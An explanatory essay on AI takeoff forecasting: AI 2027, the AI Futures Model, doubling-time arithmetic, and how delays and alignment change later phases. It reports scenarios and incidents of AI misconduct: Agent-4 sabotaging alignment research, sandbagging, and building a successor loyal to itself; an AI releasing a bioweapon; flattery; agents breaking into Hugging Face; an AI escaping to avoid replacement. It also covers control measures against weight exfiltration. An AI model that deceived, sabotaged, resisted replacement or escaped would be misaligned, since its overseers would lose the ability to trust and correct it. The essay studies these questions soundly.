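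Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued that most of AI's value will come from its use throughout the economy. They attributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity to research. They also suggested that AI might automate research after most other work, which would change the order of the phases as well as their length. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that most of the value may eventually lie outside research, but expect companies to automate their own research early because they have the incentive and data to do it.

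Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, compared with the authors' 0.3. Three of them also estimated the gap between superhuman AI researcher and superintelligent AI researcher. They expected it to last a year, compared with the authors' 0.3, though they thought humans alone would need 11.5 years, less than the authors' 19. Their medians imply that AI would speed up the work about twelvefold on average, while the authors' imply more than sixtyfold, so the two groups disagree mostly about how much AI helps rather than how much research remains.

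Surveys of AI researchers suggest even longer gaps. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people, most of them working on AI, to suppose that machines could do most jobs as well as a typical human, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human at most jobs within two years of that point and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. By contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland give about even odds of superintelligence within thirteen months of an AI that can merely code. However, the survey respondents answered long before AI systems could write useful software, and few had studied the question. Their answers may also depend heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project notes that researchers in a 2023 survey gave very different forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year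 by which the event would reach a given probability.

### When does each doubling come faster than the last?

Much of the argument about takeoff depends on one number, which forecasters call r. It is the number of times that AI's research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, so that research goes twice as fast whenever ability doubles. To double ability once, the research total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of ability therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but that research gets done at twice the speed. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the time for the last, is

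b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is greater than 1, then b is less than 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is less than 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

| r | b | Time for ten doublings |
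|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 7 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 years |

In reality, r would fall as AI approached whatever limits there are, so progress would be slower than the upper rows show. Even so, fairly similar estimates can imply a takeoff that ends within a year or one that lasts much of a decade.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4, though the AI Futures Project later found that their model had in effect used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. Tom Davidson estimated it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. They disagree mainly about how to measure progress in software. Davidson measures how much less computing power today's algorithms need to match the performance of older ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to measure how much more computing power the older algorithms would need to match today's performance.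 That number could be far larger, since some old methods might never match it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who wouldn't play as well as the best chess programs even after studying for billions of years.

Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, which they think is too little. They may be right, but progress in their sense is harder to measure, as they admit, and nobody has good measurements of it. The forecast of a faster takeoff therefore depends on the quantity with less data.

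Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a model from three main inputs: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, and the parameter r. They estimate how much AI progress would happen in a short period, rather than when AI would reach a named milestone. They guess there is a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

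To estimate the limits, Davidson interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In reply to comments, Davidson agreed that the uncertainty is much larger than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. It would also give more weight to explosions that soon reach the limits.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff models with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It has three stages. AI automates coding in the first, automates research taste in the second, and keeps improving itself in the third without needing human researchers.

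The estimate for the coding stage originally relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the hardest coding tasks the system can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters extend the trend in this number and guess what horizon a system would need to replace a company's programmers. They plot the horizon against effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, because growth in chips and staff will probably slow within a few years.

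Lifland thinks the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. He told AXRP that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills, while going from a 100-year project to a 500-year one takes few. He also argues that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite.

If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. The curve therefore reaches infinity by a fixed date, and the horizon the automated coder needs hardly affects the forecast. The critic titotal objected strongly to the use of such curves in the original timelines model. The team defended the general idea but agreed that a graph it had posted on Twitter misrepresented a typical run of the model. It also dropped one of its arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, which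 concerned the gap between companies' public and internal systems.

This dispute continued after the new model came out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters and offers an alternative with 8. Changing only the parameter that sets how quickly the doubling times shorten could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

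The AI Futures Project had already found out how much such choices matter. With comparable settings, its old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and its new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from modelling a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research at that stage and contained a bug. The team said these modelling corrections changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had. The dates have since moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

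In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the length of the coding stage, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simplest version of the uplift method needs three guesses. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 would take about 44 months.

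Estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three. Although they tried not to look at the results while choosing, they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that fit what they already believed.

### Research taste

The second stage lasts until AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. This milestone is easier than the 2025 forecast's superhuman AI researcher, which also had to be thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. The length of the stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when it takes over the coding, and how quickly that taste improves.

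In the third stage, the AI Futures Project no longer looks for a single value of r. Once a company has more automated coders than it can supply with experiments, better coding helps less and less, so acceleration has to come mainly from choosing better experiments. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but the AI's taste in experiments improves, so it gets more out of each one. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The project calls this a taste-only singularity.

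With Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the 2025 takeoff model each took about 30% less time. His settings are uncertain enough that doublings still speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model. Most of the change from the old model comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste, or skill at choosing experiments, improves. The team based this estimate on how fast AI systems have moved from the bottom to the top of the human range on other measures of ability. This is better evidence than a guess, but taste may not develop in the same way as those other abilities.

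The new model's median takeoff is slower as a result. It gives a 38% chance that superintelligence arrives within about a year of the superhuman coder, which was the old model's median. It also includes growth in the supply of chips, so a company whose software progress stalls can still advance by buying hardware. This makes takeoffs lasting many decades less common than before.

Both forecasters adjust the model's output. Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. This brings the median below three years. Kokotajlo makes a similar adjustment, and says he trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. Lifland expects that a late automated coder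 would mean a slow takeoff, but Kokotajlo doubts it.

### Time to retrain

Until 2026, these models let a company benefit from a better algorithm as soon as somebody discovered it. In practice, the company first has to train a system with it, and a large training run can take months. Kokotajlo and Lifland knew about this delay in 2025 but didn't think it would determine whether an intelligence explosion happened. They also assumed that OpenBrain would mostly keep training its existing systems and rarely start from scratch.

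Retraining could still have a large effect on the speed. In their forecast, the final step to superintelligence takes about two months. If that step required training a new system for three months, it couldn't be done in two, however good the AI researchers were. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training runs explicitly. This made very fast takeoffs less likely and takeoff in general "somewhat slower".

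The same update also included changes in the opposite direction. An unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than Lifland had assumed, so he raised his estimate of that rate. He also now thinks that the best researchers get four times as much from each experiment as median ones, up from 3.7.

Brendan Halstead, who made the forecasts with Kokotajlo and Lifland, adjusts both ends of the range by hand. He measures takeoff from the automated coder to AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months, in case real research contains delays that nobody has thought to model. He also sets a maximum of two, five or ten years in most simulations, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. The six-month minimum is a guess,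 but the model did omit one such delay, retraining time, until that summer.

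## When does a forecast remain valid after its first date slips?

When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he still expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later. This expectation requires an assumption about the later phases, because the 2025 takeoff forecast applies only if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

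Let T be the date of the first milestone and G the length of the gap that follows it. The published estimate carries over to a new date t if, for every length g,

P(G ≤ g given T = t) = P(G ≤ g given T = March 2027)

If the gap between milestones doesn't depend on when the first one is reached, a delay to the first milestone pushes every later date back by the same amount. Otherwise, the gap needs a new estimate.

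A forecaster who worked out in advance how the gap between phases depends on the start date can still use her forecast when that date slips. If the start moves to 2029, she uses the probabilities she already has for a 2029 start. But most published forecasts give the gap for only one start date, so readers have to decide for themselves whether the same gap applies to a later start.

### Two clocks

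Medical statisticians face the same problem when they follow patients through the stages of a disease. A patient's cancer might return two years after surgery and spread to another organ three years later. A clock-reset model restarts at zero when the cancer returns, so the spread happens at year three. A clock-forward model keeps counting from the surgery, so the spread happens at year five. The choice matters because each model ties the patient's risk to the time on its own clock.

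For AI, the natural forward clock is the calendar. Write h for the rate at which superintelligence tends to arrive once a superhuman coder exists. The chance of still waiting after a time g is then

clock-reset: P(G > g given T = t) = exp(−∫₀^g h(s) ds)

clock-forward: P(G > g given T = t) = exp(−∫ₜ^(t+g) h(u) du)

The start date t affects only the second formula. As an invented example, suppose the chance of superintelligence is 20% in the first year after the coder arrives and 30% in the second, if it hasn't come already. In a clock-reset model, those figures apply whenever the coder arrives. In a clock-forward model, they apply to 2027 and 2028, and the chances for 2029 and 2030 might be 40% and 50%, because companies will own more chips by then.

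| Model | Coder arrives | Superintelligence within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | January 2027 | 20% | 44% |
| Clock-reset | January 2029 | 20% | 44% |
| Clock-forward | January 2029 | 40% | 70% |

The two models give the same predictions for a coder that arrives in 2027, so a forecast for that year doesn't show which model its author believes.

Statisticians can also combine the two approaches, restarting the clock when a patient reaches a new stage but letting the date of arrival affect the risk of moving on. With records of enough patients, they can estimate whether people who reach a stage late spend more or less time in it than others. Forecasters of takeoff have no such records and have to argue from what they think drives the later phases.

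### What follows the calendar

Computing power is the most obvious driver of AI progress whose growth doesn't depend on reaching a milestone. The AI Futures Project expects growth in chips and staff to slow because of limits on such things as chip production, investment and recruitment. In its new model, lower projections for both were enough to push back the forecast date for a superhuman coder by about a year.

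Slower growth in computing power also lengthens later phases. Suppose, for illustration, that a phase requires sixteen times as much computing power and gets no help from better software. If computing power quadruples every year, the phase takes two years. If growth has slowed to 50% a year by the time the phase begins, it takes almost seven.

A delay can increase uncertainty through the same arithmetic. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast of the automated coder. The project replied that it should on average, but that the forecasters might become less confident if the milestone began to look further away. A sixteenfold uncertainty about how much computing power the coder needs translates into two years of uncertainty about its arrival while computing power is growing fast, and nearly seven years once growth is slow.

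Kokotajlo, however, is partly inclined to think that a late takeoff should be extremely fast. If the first milestone comes late, companies will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then. The methods that reach the milestone will probably use that power wastefully, which leaves a lot of room for quick improvement.

Both arguments can be right, because one is about how many chips a company owns when takeoff begins and the other is about how quickly it gets more. A late takeoff would probably start with a large stock that grows slowly. If better software alone can make each doubling of AI's research ability faster than the last, the stock matters more and Kokotajlo's argument is stronger. If software progress stalls, the company has to wait for new chips, and a late start means a longer wait.

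A delay could also shorten the next phase, in which AI's research taste catches up with the best human's, because AI keeps improving at other things in the meantime. In August 2026 Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing between research options on tasks with checkable answers. If that skill keeps improving while some part of coding holds up the first milestone, much of the next phase's progress will already have been made when that phase begins. Halstead instead took the result as a sign that human-level coding was closer too, because he expects the two abilities to advance together.

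Elections and rivals also follow their own schedules. If the events of *AI 2027* happened two years later, a different president would be in office when the committee votes on whether to slow down. A competitor that is six months behind in 2027 might have caught up or given up by 2029. So even if the technical phases take as long as forecast, the people making decisions at the branch point may face a different situation.

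### Stretching the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. It estimated the pace ratio, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, at roughly 65%.

Simple stretching divides every interval since publication by the pace ratio. The scenario came out in April 2025, and for this exercise the project treated takeoff as filling the whole of 2027. The start of that year was 21 months after publication and the end was 33 months after:

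21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, which is December 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, which is June 2029

These match the project's own figures of late 2027 and mid-2029. Takeoff now lasts about a year and a half instead of a year, so simple stretching assumes that the gap grows with the delay.

It also assumes that actual progress will stay at 65% of the scenario's pace. To account for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project first tuned the AI Futures Model so that takeoff ran from late 2027 to mid-2029 without that slowdown. Adding the slowdown back in moved takeoff to the period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

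| Method | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scenario | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 | 12 months |
| Late start with the same gap | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | 12 months |
| Simple stretching at 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | About 18 months |
| Stretching adjusted for slower growth | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 24 months |

The second row shows a clock-reset model's result for the same late start. Superintelligence arrives about a year and a half earlier there than in the last row, although both start from the same scenario and measured pace. The adjustment delays the start of takeoff by about six months and the end by about twelve, because the slowdown has had longer to take effect by then.

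The adjusted dates are more sensible than the simple ones if growth slows down, but a slowdown is less certain than it looks. By August, Halstead was warning that nobody had updated the model's projections of computing power and staff since December, and that he now expected AI companies to spend more than those projections implied.

A deeper problem with stretching the timeline is that progress may be behind schedule without being slower than predicted. Part of the shortfall arose because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the story began. If that speed-up has since grown as fast as predicted, but from a lower starting point, then reality is behind by a fixed number of months, and the right correction is to delay the later dates by that number rather than multiplying the intervals. The project conceded in August that the error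 was real, but said that "pace" described it less naturally than it described the other measures.

Some parts of the story can't sensibly be stretched, such as OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its competitors. Dividing that lead by 0.65 would lengthen it to roughly five to fourteen months, but the project estimated that the actual gap between the top American companies was two months at most. This difference matters more if takeoff is long. A company with a nine-month lead could go through a nine-month takeoff largely on its own. With a two-month lead and a two-year takeoff, several companies would go through it together, and a committee that controlled only one of them couldn't stop the race by voting to slow down.

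Kokotajlo and Lifland made their own forecasts rather than simply adopting the stretched dates. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and he expected takeoff to last about a year. Since 2025, his expected start had moved later but his expected takeoff length had hardly changed, much as in a clock-reset model. Lifland expected coding to be fully automated in the early 2030s and takeoff to last about two years.

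By August the project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Dividing the time from publication to the original date, the start of 2027, by each pace gives 28 and 35 months, so a difference of 15 percentage points in the estimate of the past pace moves the milestone by seven months.

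Then, in November, the delay seemed to disappear. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that, if METR was right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

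Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from their report as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. The METR report also measures progress by scores on well-specified tests, but research includes a lot of work that such tests don't cover.

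If METR is roughly right, though, the February calculation failed because its pace ratio averaged over many things, including benchmark scores, company valuations and chips. That made it a poor guide to whether the feedback from AI to AI research was early or late. Because that feedback largely determines how the later phases go, a forecaster who has to choose one measure for revising the takeoff dates should use the speed-up in research rather than the average, even though the speed-up is harder to measure.

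### A late milestone is evidence

Even if nothing in the later phases depends on the calendar date, a late first milestone can still change the forecast of the time between it and the next milestone, because the delay is evidence about how hard the whole project is.

In a simple example with invented figures, a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI research is easy to automate and a 50% chance that it is hard.

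| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first milestone arrives on time | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that the next gap is shorter than a year | 80% | 30% |

Before anything happens, her probability of a short gap is the average of 80% and 30%, which is 55%. The first milestone has a 45% chance of arriving on time, made up of 35% from the easy world and 10% from the hard one. If it does arrive on time, the chance that she lives in the easy world rises to 35/45, or 78%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 15/55, or 27%. Her probability of a short gap becomes

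on time: 0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.3 ≈ 69%

late: 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.3 ≈ 44%

A delay doesn't lengthen the next gap in either world, so an engineer who knew which world she was in could correctly use a clock-reset model. The forecaster doesn't know which world she is in, and a late milestone is evidence that she is probably in the hard one. If she keeps her 55% and changes only the year, she ignores that evidence.

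How much she should lower her estimate depends on why the milestone was late. If a fire at a chip factory would have delayed it in either world, the delay isn't evidence about difficulty, and her probability stays at 55%. A forecaster who wants to keep an old gap should be able to name a cause like this. Her case is more convincing if she named it beforehand, since excuses are usually easy to find afterward.

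The AI Futures Model shows the same pattern as the toy case. Overall, 17% of its simulations accelerate at least as sharply as the 2025 takeoff model. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share is 35%, so it must be below 17% among the rest. One reason is that some settings make AI more helpful to researchers both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. Another is that the forecasters deliberately linked how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at choosing experiments.

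That link is plausible, but it is an assumption of the model, so the result isn't independent evidence that late takeoffs would be slow.

An early success is also evidence. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. The AI Futures Project reported that he had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Someone who only rescaled the forecast's dates to match the faster pace would have missed this second change, which reduced how far AI had to go.

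### "As fast as is technically feasible"

A forecaster also has to decide which delays count as misses. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't been clear about this. It had implied in its supplementary materials that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. In practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

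They decided that all their forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They thought this was more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown was, and they edited the supplementary materials to match.

The decision makes the three forecasters' numbers easier to compare, because they are all answering the same question. It also separates disagreements about technology from disagreements about politics. If a treaty halts large training runs in 2028 and no automated coder appears by 2030, the treaty would explain why, and the technical forecast would remain untested. But the decision makes the project's older medians harder to interpret, because readers can't be sure which question each forecaster was answering.

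What people outside the field mostly want to know is when these systems will actually arrive, and the conditional forecast answers only part of that. The rest depends on how likely a slowdown is and what would happen during one:

P(arrives by 2030) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrives by 2030 given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrives by 2030 given slowdown)

In August, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If we assume that this is the chance without a serious slowdown, and that a slowdown would reduce it to 20%, then a 30% chance of a slowdown gives an overall probability of 48%. A 70% chance of a slowdown gives 32%. The slowdown figures are invented, and the project doesn't provide its own.

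Even 60% may be the wrong number to put into that formula, because governments are more likely to intervene if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose the coder would arrive by 2030 in half of all possible worlds if everyone went at full speed, and that governments intervene in 80% of those fast worlds but only 20% of the slow ones. Among the worlds where nobody intervenes and development does go at full speed, the coder arrives by 2030 in only one in five. Anyone who graded the forecaster on those worlds alone would wrongly conclude that she had been far too optimistic about the technology, even though she was right that full speed gives even odds.

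The condition is also vague. Taken literally, it might rule out a shortage of money, yet the AI Futures Model includes limits on investment. The November update has a better version, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but it doesn't define how much regulation or corporate caution counts as substantial. The forecasters would need to define that before the date arrives, or they could use the condition to excuse almost any miss.

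Planners can't assume that the condition will hold or that it will fail. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thought the November update leaned too far towards 2027. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, and pointed out that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments coordinated to slow the pace. He considered a plan bad if it needed more time than 2027 allowed, and equally bad if it would fail if the crucial events came later.

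Delays caused by AI that people can't trust are the hardest to classify. If a company has a system that could replace its programmers but doesn't use it because it might be working against them, the delay looks like a deliberate slowdown, but it looks more like a technical limit when the system's code is so unreliable or deceptive that using it saves no time. Halstead thought it plausible that alignment, together with AI's ability to reason honestly and well, would be what delays the automated coder.

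## Why do the later phases depend on alignment?

Alignment affects both what happens in the later phases and when. A company that doesn't trust its best AI system can keep using it anyway, or stop until it has one it can trust. If it keeps going, superintelligence may come sooner and with goals nobody wanted. If it stops, the length of the delay may have little to do with how fast AI can do research.

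### The vote in *AI 2027*

The AI systems in the story become less aligned with each generation. The AI Futures Project describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. Agent-3 is honest only about things its training process can check, and otherwise tends to tell people what they want to hear. Agent-4 knows that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and works against the company. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions it can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest.

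The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that detect particular topics in the network's internal activity keep flagging deception and AI takeover, but they also give false alarms. Researchers also train some misaligned models on purpose and find that their methods would neither fix the misalignment nor reliably detect it. They therefore can't tell whether Agent-4 is scheming.

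The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even a less capable one. Opponents of the plan reply that the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee of officials and executives has to decide.

If the oversight committee votes to race, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Executives and officials hand the AI more and more decisions because its judgment is better than theirs. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments agree to run their AI on new chips that can only serve a merged set of goals. This seems to end the arms race, but both countries' systems are misaligned, so the chips serve the AIs' goals instead of the governments'. By 2030 robots can keep the economy going without people, and the AI releases a biological weapon.

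Lifland is less sure about that last step than the story suggests. He told Filan that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources, though many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He places the point of no return in late 2027, at least two years before the AI uses the weapon. The AI spends those years making sure it can survive without human help.

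If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and switches to a safer way of building AI. OpenBrain's lead is only a few months, so it can't test the new systems properly, but they turn out to be aligned. America and China then make much the same deal as in the other ending, but here only China's AI is misaligned. People living through 2028 would see a treaty and a boom in robots in either ending, so they could learn little from a peaceful year about which one they were in.

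### The ending the authors couldn't write

The endings have very different outcomes but similar timing, because the slowdown lasts only a few months. The short slowdown is not evidence that alignment takes a few months, because Lifland told Filan that the team's attempts at a good ending with a longer delay had needed unrealistic geopolitical assumptions. In the story, a longer delay would let China catch up.

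The short delay comes from assuming success. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment takes three months in 20% of possible worlds and five years in the other 80%, and that no company can wait more than three months. Good endings then occur only in the 20%. Someone who looked only at good endings would conclude that alignment takes three months, when it usually takes five years.

Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier than it should in the slowdown ending. He said all the authors would at least accept that the people in it had no good reason to be confident.

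The team made no forecast for alignment comparable to its takeoff forecast. Lifland thinks misalignment was probably the team's median view before it started writing, and says he is generally confused about the chance that alignment will go well. He has since worked on a very simple model in which that chance depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. A fuller model would track an AI's goals step by step, along with what tests reveal and what people believe. He doubts it would be much use until someone can estimate how a given training process shapes an AI's goals.

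That leaves a serious gap in the forecast, which has detailed but shaky numbers for how long research takes and almost nothing on how long people would need before they could trust the results.

### How mistrust slows research

If mistrust halved the progress multiplier throughout a phase, the phase would last twice as long.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-3's flattery makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the alignment research most likely to expose it, and on any capabilities research that would lead to its replacement.

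Checking also takes time. Suppose a job would take a researcher ten hours and an AI ten minutes. If the company trusts the AI, the job goes sixty times faster. If it doesn't, and a person has to spend two hours checking the result, the job goes less than five times faster, and a quicker AI would barely help. A reckless company could skip the check and keep the sixtyfold speed-up, at least until something went wrong, so a cautious company could fall behind in a close race.

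In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo predicted several halts on the way to superintelligence, some of which would mean restarting training with a different design. Three halts of four months each would double the length of a one-year takeoff. He also expects a "safety tax", the extra money, computing power and time that an aligned system requires. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the highest possible speed.

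Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers might plausibly do it in a few years. The difficulty is getting trustworthy AI researchers before anyone has solved alignment. When Rodriguez asked why a month or two wouldn't be enough, Kokotajlo answered in part that most things take more than three months. That is a weak argument about researchers who think a hundred times faster than people, but his estimate of a few years takes their speed into account.

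Safety failures have already changed OpenAI's schedule. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In September, after further incidents, the company announced a broader pause in training and other tool-using work with its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

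Two weeks is about 4% of a one-year takeoff. Shelving a release changes a date the public can see, but the company still has the model and may be able to use it for research. The September pause is more relevant to takeoff, because systems that use tools are the ones that could do the research. OpenAI set no date for resuming training, but said it would do so when it was confident in additional safeguards.

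### Would an AI build its own replacement?

AI systems might also slow their own improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argued that a more capable AI threatens its predecessor for the same reasons it threatens people. An AI that can't align its successor therefore has a reason not to build one. If he is right, takeoff could stall soon after AI becomes able to do all the research, without any human deciding to stop it.

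Filan made a similar point to Lifland, that if alignment is hard for us, it will probably be hard for AI too. Lifland agreed that there was some connection. In the story, Agent-4 holds back capabilities research partly to gain time to align Agent-5. But he gave several reasons why Agent-4 might succeed where OpenBrain had failed. He guessed that at least a thousand times as much thought, adjusted for quality, goes into aligning Agent-5 as human researchers could have given it. Agent-4 may only need to pass on goals that training has already produced once, which could be easier than instilling new ones. Depending on the training method, an AI might also be able to change itself gradually and check at each step that its goals had survived.

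Passing on a goal like gaining power creates a problem because, as Filan pointed out, an Agent-5 that wants power for itself is a rival to Agent-4. In the story, Agent-4 avoids this by giving its successor the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 instead.

Salib's argument also depends on the AI caring about what happens after its replacement. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't care about being shut down, although the collective tries to preserve itself. An AI that simply liked advancing research might build its successor without hesitation.

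An AI that is reluctant to help build its successor may have little choice, because its developer or a competitor can train the next system without it, and refusing openly would reveal that it had goals of its own. Lifland thinks an AI in this position has the strongest case for escaping from its company. So an AI that can't align its successor might try to escape, which is much worse than a delay. Such reluctance is a reason to allow for slower takeoffs, but nobody should count on AI systems to be cautious when their developers aren't.

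### A plan that adds ten years

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* forecasts how governments would behave, but its successful alignment is a hope rather than a forecast. Filan suggested, and Lifland agreed, that in its next scenario the team would instead forecast technical progress and hope that governments make good decisions.

That scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as, at its most basic, an arms control deal. America and China declare where their AI chips are and let each other inspect the data centres. They stop all new training for a while, then resume it under a capability limit that they raise together. Companies have to publish their research, though not their models' weights.

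In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the limit, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Astral Codex Ten explains that the plan doesn't rely on these systems being aligned. Connections to the outside are so slow that copying a system's weights over the network would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything it does. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the governments delay building one until 2040, when they trust the alignment work.

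*A Short Summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide to the scenario, quotes a passage in which AI goes from matching top experts to superintelligence in two months by default. Under the plan, this step takes about five years. The extra time comes from a decision to wait for alignment, which no estimate of research speed would have predicted. Even the 2040 date is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander writes that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should wait until then.

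The scenario calls a complete halt to AI development Plan S. The AI Futures Project would prefer this plan if it could rely on a treaty to last and if more capable AI didn't help much with safety. But it thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after about thirty years. Alexander adds that China might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that a secret project using them could reach superintelligence in a little over a decade.

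A long wait also changes the next phase if the deal fails, because companies would keep adding chips during the slowdown. Kokotajlo said a new race might then start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. To prevent this, the plan puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would expect its rival to seize its data centres, so it would destroy its own first.

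The politics attract the most doubt. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give a 5–20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Axios' *First look* (2026) mentions a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an administration that had only recently come to support AI safety. Kokotajlo replied that it was still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably wouldn't listen.

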